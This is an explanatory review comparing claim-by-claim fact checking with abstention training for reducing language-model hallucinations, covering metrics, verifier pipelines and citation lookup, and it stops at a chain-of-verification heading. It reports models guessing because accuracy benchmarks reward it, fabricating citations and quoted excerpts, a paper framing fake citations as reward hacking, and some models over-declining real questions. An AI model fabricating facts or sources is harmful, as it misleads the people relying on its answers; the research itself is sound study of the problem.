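# Checking answers claim by claim or training a model to abstain

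## The two approaches and how they are measured

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text by predicting one word after another. Much of that text is true, but some is false and reads like the rest. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines them as plausible but false statements.

Two kinds of methods are used to reduce the hallucinations that reach readers. Claim checking splits an answer into short factual statements and judges each one. Abstention training teaches the model to reply "I don't know" to questions it would probably get wrong. The two are hard to compare because claim checking works on single statements, while abstention training usually works on whole questions. Another difficulty is that accuracy, the score most of the field reports, does not improve when a system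 withholds a false statement.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model of the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three dates, all wrong. Their explanation starts with pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. A model can learn spelling from its patterns and the names of capital cities because they appear often, but birthdays follow no pattern, and an obscure person's may appear once or never. From this they derive a lower bound on the error rate. If 20% of the birthday facts in the corpus appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the corpus contains no errors.

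Later training could teach the model to admit what it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests discourage this. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so a correct answer scores 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", scores 0. A blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it scores 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than "I don't know" scores. Their proof is essentially that any answer with a chance of being right, however small, scores higher on average than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks that they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the other gives partial credit at best. Developers choose between models by these scores, so the models they choose still tend to guess.

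OpenAI reported that its o4-mini model got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%, on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model was two percentage points more accurate but made almost three times as many errors.

Some school exams have long dealt with this by deducting points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same and stating the penalty in the question. The model is told to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If its answer has probability *p* of being right, its average score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *p* is above *t*. The penalty is 1 point at *t* = 0.5 and 9 points at *t* = 0.9.

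Kalai, Nachum and colleagues later tested this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They gave four frontier models a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. For Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 71% to 61%, while a score that subtracts a point for each error rose from 0.43 to 0.52. These figures imply that errors fell from 28% of questions to 9%. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised the scores of all four models, even when errors carried no penalty. In the no-penalty case, the researchers used a variant that picks the better of two answers and never abstains.

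So accuracy scoring penalises a safeguard that works, but the experiment doesn't settle whether such scoring made the models guess in the first place. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a related criticism of the 2025 analysis, which names both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes but does not separate them empirically. Telling a model that errors are bad is not enough either. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked 36 models 6,000 hard questions and told them that abstaining is better than a wrong answer, yet only three gave more right answers than wrong ones.

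A model can also repeat a popular misconception, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, and do so with full confidence. Rewarding the model for abstaining when unsure does little to prevent these confident errors. An outside source may still contradict them, which is a large part of the case for checking claims.

### One wrong year, in two answers

In an invented example, a user asks a model for a short biography of a botanist, Edith Varrow. The model's text makes 20 factual claims, and all are true except one, which says she became a professor in 1931 instead of 1934. Another user asks only what year Varrow became a professor, and the model answers "1931". The same error is one of 20 claims in the biography but the only claim in the short answer.

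Claim checking suits the biography. The first step is to break the text into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one fact. A sentence such as "Varrow, born in Leeds, became a professor in 1931" is half true, so no single verdict fits it. A verifier, which may be another model or a program, then judges each claim, with or without outside evidence. The system can delete or correct the claims that fail, so the reader gets a biography with 19 claims, or one with 20 and the correct year. *FActScore* (2023) established this procedure as a way to grade models. The score is the share of claims that a chosen source supports, here 95%. *OpenFActScore* (2025) states the score's assumptions: whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, the source does not contradict itself, and every claim counts equally, so a wrong year lowers the score as much as a wrong drug dose would. The score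 also does not penalize omissions, so a model can raise it by writing less.

Abstention training suits short questions. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews older methods, which put a set of questions to the model, label the ones beyond its knowledge "I don't know", and train it on the result. Newer methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a score steers it towards the better ones. A typical scheme gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Both kinds of training build the decision into the model, which then replies with an answer or with "I don't know". If the training has worked, the second user gets "I don't know" instead of "1931".

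Selective answering lies between these two approaches. The model answers as usual, a separate confidence estimator scores the answer, and the system withholds it if the score falls below a threshold. The comparison of two answers in the Gemini experiment is an estimator of this kind. Selective answering resembles claim checking in that it leaves the model unchanged and acts after the answer is written, but it usually accepts or rejects the whole answer, as abstention training does. An operator can change the threshold at any time to make the system answer more or less often, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained to abstain mostly stays at the answer rate its training produced.

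The two approaches can overlap. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) split a scientific claim into the conditions it depends on, check each against evidence, and use the results to decide whether the system should give a verdict.

### Two reasons to say "I don't know"

The question about Varrow's professorship has an answer, and the model got it wrong. Suppose instead that someone asks in what year she won the Nobel Prize, which she never did. No amount of knowledge would produce a correct year. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field, keep these apart as a matter of the model's knowledge and a matter of the query. (They add human values, which covers refusals of harmful requests and is a separate subject.)

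This difference matters when assembling training data. Every model should abstain when a question has no answer, so the same labels work for all models. For an answerable question, the right label depends on whether the particular model would answer correctly, and it can become outdated when the model changes. Confidence scores are also better suited to answerable questions because, as Wen and colleagues note, a model's confidence is a poor indicator of whether a query is answerable at all.

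In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include false premises, missing details, outdated information and questions with no known answer. Extra training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average. Those models are now well behind the frontier, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models show internal signs of recognizing that a problem has no solution but still fail to abstain.

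*I-CALM* (2026) observes that much of the research on abstention concerns unanswerable questions. A good result on those is weak evidence that a model will also decline questions that have answers it doesn't know. Claim checking will probably also handle some errors better than others. A source would probably contradict "Varrow won the Nobel Prize in 1938", but if the user's question was ambiguous and the model misread it, every claim in the reply can be true and the reply still useless.

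### Counting answers and counting errors

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 48 of every 100 questions and got 26 wrong, so its coverage is 48% and its risk is 26/48, or 54%. For o4-mini, coverage is 99% and risk is 76%.

Papers more often report a "hallucination rate", and the phrase has no fixed meaning. OpenAI divides errors by all questions. Jackson and colleagues divide them by the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, a measure of how often it bluffs when it lacks the answer. The SimpleQA counts give quite different pictures depending on the choice:

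| Measure | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 48% | 99% |
| Accuracy (right answers among all questions) | 22% | 24% |
| Errors among all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Risk (errors among answers given) | 54% | 76% |
| Errors among questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

Any single metric also assigns a value to abstention, usually implicitly. Accuracy scores an abstention the same as an error. The error rate across all questions scores it the same as a correct answer, so a system can improve its result by withholding answers at random. Jackson and colleagues subtract wrong answers from right ones, which places abstention halfway between the two, and they acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth among their 36 models.

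Zhang and colleagues give a clearer example, in which one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first model answers only 0.05% of all questions wrongly, compared with 8% for the second, but it also answers only 4.95% correctly, compared with 72%. Neither comparison is enough to tell which model is better at choosing what to decline, because the second might also reach 99% if it gave only its surest answers. A fair comparison has to test both models at the same coverage, which is the share of questions they answer.

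Two other rates measure a verifier. The detection rate is the share of false claims that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. If 100 biographies like Varrow's contain 100 false claims and 1,900 true ones in total, a verifier that flags 80 of the false claims and 95 of the true ones has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Despite the low false alarm rate, more than half of its 175 flags fall on true claims.

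All these numbers are specific to the data used to measure them. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or tune a system and the data it receives in use. Suppose a team tunes a threshold on questions about famous scientists and measures a risk of 5%. Users then ask about local politicians, and 20% of the answers are wrong at the same threshold. The shift can be subtle. Kalai and colleagues suggest that some models may wrongly answer whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, because that wording may be rare in the training text.

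### What abstaining costs in a long answer

Suppose each claim a model makes has a 97% chance of being true, independently of the others. A one-claim answer is then right 97% of the time, but a biography of 20 claims is entirely right only about 54% of the time (0.97^20).

A system that could perfectly detect flawed answers and withheld all of them would withhold 3 of 100 short answers and lose nothing of value. It would withhold about 46 of 100 biographies, discarding about 860 true claims to remove 60 false ones. A perfect claim checker would remove the same 60 claims and keep all 100 biographies. Kalai and colleagues count a biography with even one false claim as an error in their formal framework, but they add that it would be natural to consider degrees of error for open-ended text.

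Assuming that errors are independent simplifies the calculation, but errors in real text may well cluster. Measuring error rates for both claims and responses is therefore more useful than calculating one from the other. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect and 22.0% of its responses had at least one major incorrect claim. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) still reports both kinds of rate.

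A model can also abstain on part of a long answer. It might write that Varrow "later became a professor" and leave out the year, or give the year and say that it is unsure. The reader then loses at most one detail and keeps the other 19 claims, provided the model picks the right detail. Wen and colleagues treat abstention as a spectrum that includes such partial forms.

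## Splitting an answer into claims and checking them against sources

Claim checking usually takes five steps. The system splits an answer into atomic claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, drops any that no source could confirm or refute, looks for evidence about the rest, and gives each a verdict. Language models do most of this work, so every step can add errors.

### Three sentences from the biography

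Suppose the invented biography of Edith Varrow includes these sentences: "Varrow, born in Leeds, became a professor in 1931. In that post she catalogued the mosses of the Pennines and named two new species. Her field notes are a joy to read." As before, only the year is wrong.

The splitter is usually a language model with a prompt and a few worked examples. It splits the first two sentences into two claims each. One of the claims, "She named two new species in that post", doesn't identify the woman or the post, so a search for it would probably find nothing useful. The second step therefore replaces "she" with "Edith Varrow" and "in that post" with "as a professor". The third step drops the remark about the field notes because it is an opinion. The system then looks Varrow up in a biographical dictionary and compares each claim with her entry.

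| Claim | Content of the entry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Edith Varrow was born in Leeds | Birthplace: Leeds | Supported |
| Edith Varrow became a professor in 1931 | Professor from 1934 | Refuted |
| As a professor, Edith Varrow catalogued the mosses of the Pennines | Catalogue of Pennine mosses, 1938 | Supported |
| As a professor, Edith Varrow named two new species | Nothing on new species | Insufficient evidence |

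The fourth claim is true, but the entry doesn't cover it. Although 75% of the claims are true, the text scores 50% (2 out of 4) if the system counts missing evidence against a claim, or 67% (2 out of 3) if it leaves such claims out.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

*FActScore* used biographies because most of their statements are specific and Wikipedia covers many people. The study had InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-assisted PerplexityAI write biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT split the biographies into claims, one group of freelancers corrected the splits, and another group labelled each claim against English Wikipedia. Two people labelled each claim in a tenth of the data, and they agreed on 88% to 96% of those claims, depending on which system wrote the biography. On average, Wikipedia supported 58% of the claims in a ChatGPT biography. About 40% of ChatGPT's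 sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, which is the main argument for checking units smaller than a sentence.

The researchers then automated the process, and their program estimated a system's overall score with an error of less than 2%. That is accurate enough to rank models, but the overall score can be right even when many verdicts on individual claims are wrong. If a verifier passes ten false claims and rejects ten true ones, the errors cancel out and the score is exactly right, but the verifier would be a poor tool for deciding what to delete from an answer.

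SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) checks claims against the open web instead of Wikipedia. As *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it, a model writes search queries for each claim and judges the claim from the results. SAFE also added a step that resolves vague references and a relevance check that removes claims not worth verifying. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) object in *VERISCORE* that SAFE's developers evaluated it only on the FActScore biographies. They also found that the relevance check sometimes removes claims that a source could settle.

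Their larger complaint is that both earlier methods extract every claim, whether or not it can be checked. SAFE's lists included "3.2 is a number" and "My grandpa assembled a TV", which are pointless or impossible to check. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which the researchers define as a single event or state with the details, such as time and place, that identify it. Its splitter works on one sentence at a time but also reads up to three sentences before it and one after so that it can fill in names. This combines the first three steps into one. The splitter found 2.31 verifiable claims per sentence in continuations of non-fiction books and 0.03 in short stories, so it seems to tell fact from fiction.

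Three human raters compared VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. The comparison somewhat favored VeriScore, because the raters chose the list with the least unverifiable content, which VeriScore is designed to minimize. The researchers also ran SAFE without its relevance check to save time.

### Restoring context without changing the claim

A claim needs enough context to be unambiguous, but adding too much changes what it claims. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) illustrates this with a generated biography that calls Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. One of the resulting claims is "He was a director", which is true but doesn't name him. With context restored, it becomes "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", which is false because the added words include an error from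 elsewhere in the sentence.

The same could happen to Varrow. If the rewriter replaced "in that post" with "as a professor since 1931", both claims about mosses would become false, and the checker would report three errors instead of one.

If the system instead adds context to each sentence before splitting it, it can extract the same claim more than once. For example, it extracts the claim that Tarantino is an American filmmaker from several sentences, and each copy raises the score.

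DnDScore gives the verifier a short version of each claim to judge and a longer version that only shows whom and what the claim concerns. Wanner and colleagues tested this and several other combinations on the same biographies, written by 12 language models. On average, 33% of claims were supported when they split the text without adding context, and 61.5% were supported when they added context first and used DnDScore to verify.

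Neither figure is an accuracy, so the higher one isn't necessarily better. A filter for duplicates and uninformative claims removed almost half of the claims but lowered the highest score only to 59%, so repeated claims explain little of it. The verifier had only 7 billion parameters, and a current model may handle missing names better. Still, a gap of 28 points is a good reason not to compare percentages from different pipelines.

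*TriQua* (2026) finds a similar trade-off among methods for splitting answers into claims. VeriScore's claims were the most likely to make sense on their own, but they followed from the original text less often than those of some other methods.

### How well splitters work

*DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) proposes three tests for a list of claims: together the claims should cover the whole text, each should follow from the text, and they should not repeat one another. All three tests are necessary. A splitter that returns the original sentence unchanged passes the first two, even though it hasn't split anything.

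The second test catches a failure that a verifier can't detect. Huang describes a splitter that corrects a wrong birth date while rewriting a text. If Varrow's splitter changed "1931" to "1934", the verifier would find support for the claim and pass it, but the user would still read the wrong year. A splitter must therefore copy errors unchanged, even when it could correct them.

Recent hand checks suggest that splitting an answer into claims seldom goes wrong. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 responses. They judged 409 faithful to the response (99.8%) and 397 understandable on their own (96.8%). The model had left out three other claims. That makes 17 faults, or about one per response, though most were only unclear references.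 The sample was probably an easy one, because 12 of the responses concerned subjects such as chemical elements and mountains, chosen for their long Wikipedia articles.

Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VETSCORE*, did a similar check on answers to veterinary questions. They examined the decompositions of 120 segments, most about a sentence long, and found issues in 11 (9%). Five slightly changed the meaning, three were incomplete, two left a reference unresolved and one produced uninformative claims. None invented or omitted anything.

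The 9% looks worse than Bouchard and colleagues' figures mainly because it counts segments rather than claims. Kartáč and colleagues' dataset has about four claims per segment, so if each of the 11 faulty segments out of 120 contained one bad claim, roughly 2% of claims would be faulty. They also corrected the 11 decompositions and scored them again. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores changed by an average of 0.07 in those segments and 0.006 across all 120. That is negligible for grading a model, but a changed meaning matters more when filtering an answer, because it can let a false statement through.

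Both checks are small, and in each case the people who built the pipeline ran the check. But their results agree, and splitting ordinary factual prose into claims no longer looks like the weak point.

Deciding which sentences are worth checking may be harder. In Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, people labelled 580 sentences from answers about videos as verifiable or not. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, matched these labels with a balanced accuracy of 84.2% (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of sentence). "Verifiable" here meant that a viewer could see or hear the evidence in the video, which is a narrower question than whether a text source could settle a claim, so the figure may not apply to biographies. Dropping a factual claim is a worse mistake than keeping an opinion, because the claim then goes unchecked, while keeping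 an opinion only wastes a search.

### How small a claim should be

Small claims are easier to judge consistently. Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o grade a sample that Gemini 2.5 Flash had already graded. The two models agreed on 89% to 92% of claims but only 82% to 85% of sentences, probably because a sentence can be partly right.

Splitting can also lose the connection between two claims, which may be the part that needs checking. Suppose the biography had stated that Varrow became a professor because of her catalogue of mosses. She became a professor and she wrote the catalogue, so both parts pass when checked separately. But the catalogue came out four years after her appointment, so it cannot have been the reason.

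Medical answers contain many links of this kind. A laboratory value means little without its reference range, and a diagnosis may rest on several findings together. *MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested a unit larger than the single claim, the snippet, which keeps related clauses together. Physicians had labelled 5,755 claims from 276 medical answers as true or false, and annotators grouped the claims into 2,524 snippets. Six models then judged both the single claims and the snippets without looking anything up.

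The table below shows F1 scores for false units, which combine the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. A perfect verifier scores 1. GPT-5.4 produces the automatic snippets, either by extracting claims and then grouping them or by writing the snippets directly.

| Verifier | Single claims | Human snippets | Automatic, claims grouped | Automatic, written directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
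| GPT-5.4 | 0.321 | 0.431 | 0.429 | 0.418 |
| GPT-4o | 0.344 | 0.401 | 0.301 | 0.317 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.340 | 0.389 | 0.350 | 0.377 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.316 | 0.331 | 0.235 | 0.280 |

All six verifiers did better with the human snippets than with single claims, four of them significantly. With automatic snippets, only GPT-5.4 did significantly better, and Llama 3.3 70B did significantly worse. A longer unit seems to improve a model's score if the model can follow the reasoning in it, and to lower the score otherwise. Even the best score is low, so these verifiers missed many errors, raised many false alarms, or both.

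Some of the gain may come from how F1 is calculated. A group of claims is more likely to contain an error than a single claim, and F1 tends to rise with the share of false units, even if the verifier is no better. This problem doesn't affect two other medical datasets, where Iqbal and colleagues scored whole answers and counted an answer as false if any unit in it was false. GPT-5.4's gains were smaller there, from 0.694 to about 0.72 on one dataset and from 0.672 to at most 0.693 on the other. But the texts in those datasets were usually a single sentence, so they contained few claims to group.

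Better wording also accounts for part of the improvement. Iqbal and colleagues recovered 26% of the gain on claims that belonged together by rewriting each claim to make sense alone, without grouping. They attribute the other 74% to grouping. The largest gain among those claims was on causal and conditional chains, where F1 rose from 0.304 to 0.387. Some of these advantages shrank or reversed when the verifier could also read the question and the full answer, particularly with weaker models. DnDScore uses a similar setup, keeping the claim small and providing the context separately.

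Larger units also have a drawback, since a false claim among true ones can go unnoticed. Iqbal and colleagues' guidelines therefore keep distinct facts separate and merge only those that support a single judgment. Most of Varrow's biography should stay in small pieces under that rule, because her birthplace has no bearing on the year of her appointment. By the same rule, a sentence with "because" in it should stay whole.

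### When the source is silent

*FActScore* labels relevant claims as either supported or not supported, and the second label covers quite different cases. Its researchers examined 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI and found that 13 directly contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven were mostly details that the relevant page ought to have included if they were true, such as a role in a well-known film. Five were subjective, and three were labelling mistakes.

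VeriScore began with separate labels for contradicted and inconclusive claims. Human annotators read Google results for 320 claims and found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. Song and colleagues then merged the last two labels because contradictions were so rare. As a result, VeriScore treats a claim that lacks evidence the same as one that the evidence contradicts.

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, kept the labels apart. They had three models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked samples of them. Each claim was supported, refuted or insufficient, the last meaning that the evidence didn't settle it. With *n*ₛ supported, *n*ᵣ refuted and *n*ᵤ insufficient claims out of *N*, they calculate these rates:

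- precision = *n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ᵣ)
- true rate = *n*ₛ / *N*
- false rate = *n*ᵣ / *N*
- unverifiable rate = *n*ᵤ / *N*

Of 1,000 random subjects drawn from gpt-5-mini's articles, Wikipedia covered 567. For those subjects, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and had insufficient evidence for 30.5%. Precision was 97.1%. The same articles therefore look almost entirely accurate or about one-third wrong, depending on whether the claims Wikipedia doesn't settle are excluded or counted as errors.

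Saeed and Razniewski think most of the insufficient claims reflect gaps in the evidence. They generated articles by following links from a single subject. The rate of unverifiable claims rose from 4% for subjects one link away to 43% for those six links away, while the rate of false claims never exceeded 2%. They conclude that the model was not asserting more falsehoods about more distant subjects.

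This doesn't follow, because sources are also unlikely to contradict an invented detail about an obscure person, so the false rate would stay low even if the model made up more. *FActScore* found that ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as people became rarer, even though all of them had Wikipedia pages. ChatGPT was a much older model, but the result shows that obscurity can lead to real errors as well as thin sources. Researching a sample of the insufficient claims by hand would help settle this.

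The automatic judge is least reliable when it labels a claim refuted. A person reviewed 99 of its verdicts on Wikipedia evidence, 33 of each kind, and found only 24 refuted claims among them, so at least nine of the 33 refutations were wrong. Agreement was 88% to 94% for the supported and insufficient labels. Wrong refutations hardly matter for grading, because refutations are so rare. But a system that corrects answers acts on refutations, so it would sometimes replace or delete claims that the source doesn't contradict.

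How often a source doesn't address a claim also depends on the search. VeriScore uses the claim itself as the query, and Song and colleagues found that searching for long, complex claims often fails to return relevant pages. LLMpedia searches only for the subject's name, so that the article cannot influence which evidence the judge receives. Search engines also return short snippets that may leave out the decisive sentence. *ElementCheck* describes a later method, FaStFact, that retrieves longer chunks of documents for this reason.

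Kartáč and colleagues check each claim against the excerpts that the answer cites, without searching at this stage. This measures whether the claim is faithful to its citation, not whether it is true. The excerpts need checking as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro quoted or fairly paraphrased its sources in 99.8% of cases, but Mistral Small 4 fabricated more than 14% of its excerpts.

More evidence does not always lead to better verdicts. When Iqbal and colleagues let GPT-5.4 search the web and medical abstracts in up to five rounds, its F1 on test answers was 0.497, compared with 0.491 when it relied on memory. The score reached 0.552 only when the system left 39% of the units unjudged.

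The right treatment of missing evidence depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Withholding every unsupported claim is sensible for a drug dose, but in Varrow's biography it would delete the true claim about the two new species. Marking that claim as unconfirmed would keep the information and still warn the reader.

### What a precision score leaves out

Omissions don't lower the score, so a biography reduced to "Edith Varrow was a botanist from Leeds" would score 100%. *FActScore* also excludes answers in which the model declines to write a biography. ChatGPT declined 14% of the time and InstructGPT less than 1%, and the researchers suspect that this helped ChatGPT's score.

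SAFE introduced a partial remedy, which VeriScore adopted. Besides the precision *P*, both calculate a recall *R*, which is the number of supported claims divided by a target *K*, capped at 1. The final score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). VeriScore sets *K* to the median number of claims in the models' responses to that kind of task. If *K* is 20, the full biography, with 19 of its 20 claims supported, has a precision and recall of 0.95 and scores 0.95. The short version makes two claims, both true, and scores only 0.18.

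This rewards the number of supported claims regardless of their importance, so any 20 are enough, even trivial ones. Human raters found that SAFE had split one sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place." In the Varrow example, two of four claims had support. If the splitter added that Leeds is a place, that the Pennines are hills, that Varrow was a person and that 1931 was a year, the score would rise from 50% to 75%.

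VetScore instead weights each claim by the harm it would do if it were wrong and a vet acted on it. A model rates that harm from 1 to 5, and the score is the supported share of the total weight. The weight is the rating raised to the power 2.426, chosen so that claims rated 5 make up half of the total when all five ratings are equally common. A claim rated 5 counts about 50 times as much as one rated 1. If nine claims rated 1 are supported and one rated 5 is not, the score is about 15%, compared with 90% if all claims counted equally.

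The benefit is smaller than this example suggests. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, the weighted score for each segment correlated at 0.760 with the veterinary experts' own weighted scores, while the unweighted share of supported claims correlated slightly better, at 0.770. Weighting improved the correlation only for the total amount of unsupported harm, from 0.666 to 0.740. It also doesn't account for omissions, as Kartáč and colleagues acknowledge, so an answer that gives the right dose but leaves out a dangerous interaction can still score 100%.

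True claims can also mislead in combination. Suppose Varrow accused a colleague of copying her data, and he resigned a year later because he was ill. If a biography reported the accusation and the resignation but not the illness, every claim in it would pass the check, but it could lead readers to conclude that he was guilty.

Little research measures this directly, but LLMpedia offers some indirect evidence. Saeed and Razniewski had the models write about contested subjects from neutral, left-leaning and conservative points of view. On Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia, the left-leaning articles used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" more often, while the conservative ones covered development more. Precision differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between any two points of view for the same model and topic, so the scores barely reflected the differences in framing. The experiment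 did not test whether either version misled readers.

A claim can also be true in general but wrong for the person asking. Iqbal and colleagues labelled each snippet twice, once as a general medical statement and once for the patient in the question. The labels differed for 124 of the 2,524 snippets. We can infer from the overall rates that most of these were wrong in general but right for the patient, and that only about 1% of all snippets were right in general but wrong for the patient. A medical reference would support the recommendations in that 1%, even though the patient should not follow them.

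## Asking whether things exist and having the model check itself

When no source covers a claim, another option is to question the model again. A model that made up a book may name different authors when asked more than once, and one that put the wrong year in a long biography may still give the right year when asked only for that. These checks need no search engine, but they miss any error the model repeats.

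### Direct and indirect questions

Existence probing means checking whether a person, work or other thing named in an answer exists. References suit it well because most titles are clearly real or clearly not. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could identify the references they had made up. They drew 200 topics at random from a standard classification of computer science and asked each of six models for five existing references per topic, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as real if a Bing search for the exact phrase returned any results. Four computer scientists labelled 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each person's labels matched the Bing results on at least 99. By the Bing test, GPT-4 had made up 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6% and the largest Llama 2 model 66.2%.

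The researchers then questioned each model about the titles it had produced in two ways. The direct question is "Is there a paper entitled ...?" The model answers it ten times, and the score is the share of yes answers. The indirect question is who wrote the paper, which presupposes that it exists. The model answers in three separate sessions, so that one answer can't influence the next, and then estimates how much the author lists overlap.

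The indirect form comes from police interviewing, where detectives question witnesses separately and ask them to describe what they saw. Two lists of authors seldom match unless the model has seen those names with that title or can guess them from it, whereas two answers to a yes/no question often agree by chance.

Agrawal and colleagues measured both forms by the probability that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen fake one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. With GPT-4, the two forms performed about equally well, at 0.878 for the indirect question and 0.887 for the best wording of the direct question. The indirect question did better with ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Averaging the two forms gave the best result for every model, though neither form worked well on the smallest Llama 2 models.

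The indirect question is useful only when the model answers it several times. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built more than 60,000 nonexistent terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry". Six small open models failed to reject 16.2% of them when asked whether they existed, and 33.4% when asked what they meant. Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate rose from 3% to 35% for invented terms, but was about 29% with either question for invented events, works and places. Asking about a detail therefore often leads the model to make something up. Agrawal and colleagues' method relies on these inventions tending to differ from one session to the next. A system that asked "Who wrote it?" once and trusted the reply would do worse than one that asked whether the paper exists.

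The method fails when a fake title resembles a real one. GPT-4 made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and in all three sessions named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The method also raises a false alarm when the model recalls a real title but not its authors. Agrawal and colleagues consider the first failure worse, since a false alarm only means the reader misses a genuine reference.

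A high rejection rate can also be misleading. Jung and Gonen found that the models that best rejected invented things also tended to decline questions about real ones, so part of their success came from a general reluctance to answer. Even when a model correctly declined to describe an invented thing, its reply sometimes included false information about something related (11 of 64 replies).

### Looking citations up

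Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a publication index would detect fake references more accurately than the model does. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, used two, Crossref and Semantic Scholar. Their program looks up the citation's digital identifier, if it has one, and searches both indexes for the title. It then scores each record it finds against the citation:

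*s* = 0.60*t* + 0.20*a* + 0.15*y* + 0.05*v*

Here *t* is the similarity of the titles, *a* the overlap in authors' surnames, *y* the agreement of the years (1 if equal, 0.5 if one year apart, otherwise 0) and *v* the similarity of the venues. Each citation gets one of three labels based on its score, and the researchers compared these labels with their own judgments on 100 citations.

| Label | Score | Result of the hand check |
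|---|---|---|
| Existing | 0.85 or more | 31 of 32 were real |
| Unresolved | 0.60 to 0.85 | Of 35, 16 were fabricated, 4 real and 15 still unclear |
| Fabricated | Below 0.60, or no record found | 29 of 33 were fabricated, 2 real |

The "exists" and "fabricated" labels are fairly reliable, but many citations are left unresolved. Zhao and colleagues asked four models, all well behind today's best, for short academic paragraphs with references. Under the plainest instructions, 38% of Claude Sonnet's citations existed, 16% were fabricated and 46% were unresolved. For GPT-4o the figures were 24%, 28% and 48%. The hand check suggests that nearly half of the unresolved citations were fabricated, so a system that accepted them would let through many fakes, while one that deleted them would lose some real papers.

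A citation labelled "existing" can also have wrong details. Suppose a model cites Varrow's catalogue of Pennine mosses with the correct title, author and publisher but dates it 1931 instead of 1938. The wrong year adds nothing to the score, but the other parts add up to exactly 0.85, enough for the top label. The fake operations research title might pass as well. In its usual form, the title measure that Zhao and colleagues chose gives full marks when one title contains all the words of the other. With Hillier and Lieberman as authors and the year of the real book, the citation would score at least 0.95. Such cases must have been rare in the sample, since 31 of 32 "existing" citations were real, but a stricter title match would be a sensible precaution.

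When the instructions limited citations to a recent range of years, typically the five ending in 2025, the share of citations that existed fell from 38% to 12% for Claude Sonnet and from 24% to 2% for GPT-4o. Almost every citation still carried a date within the range, so checking the format would not have revealed the problem. Gaps in the indexes may explain a little of the drop, because neither index covers every preprint, workshop paper or regional journal. The lookup also doesn't test whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it.

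### Chain-of-verification

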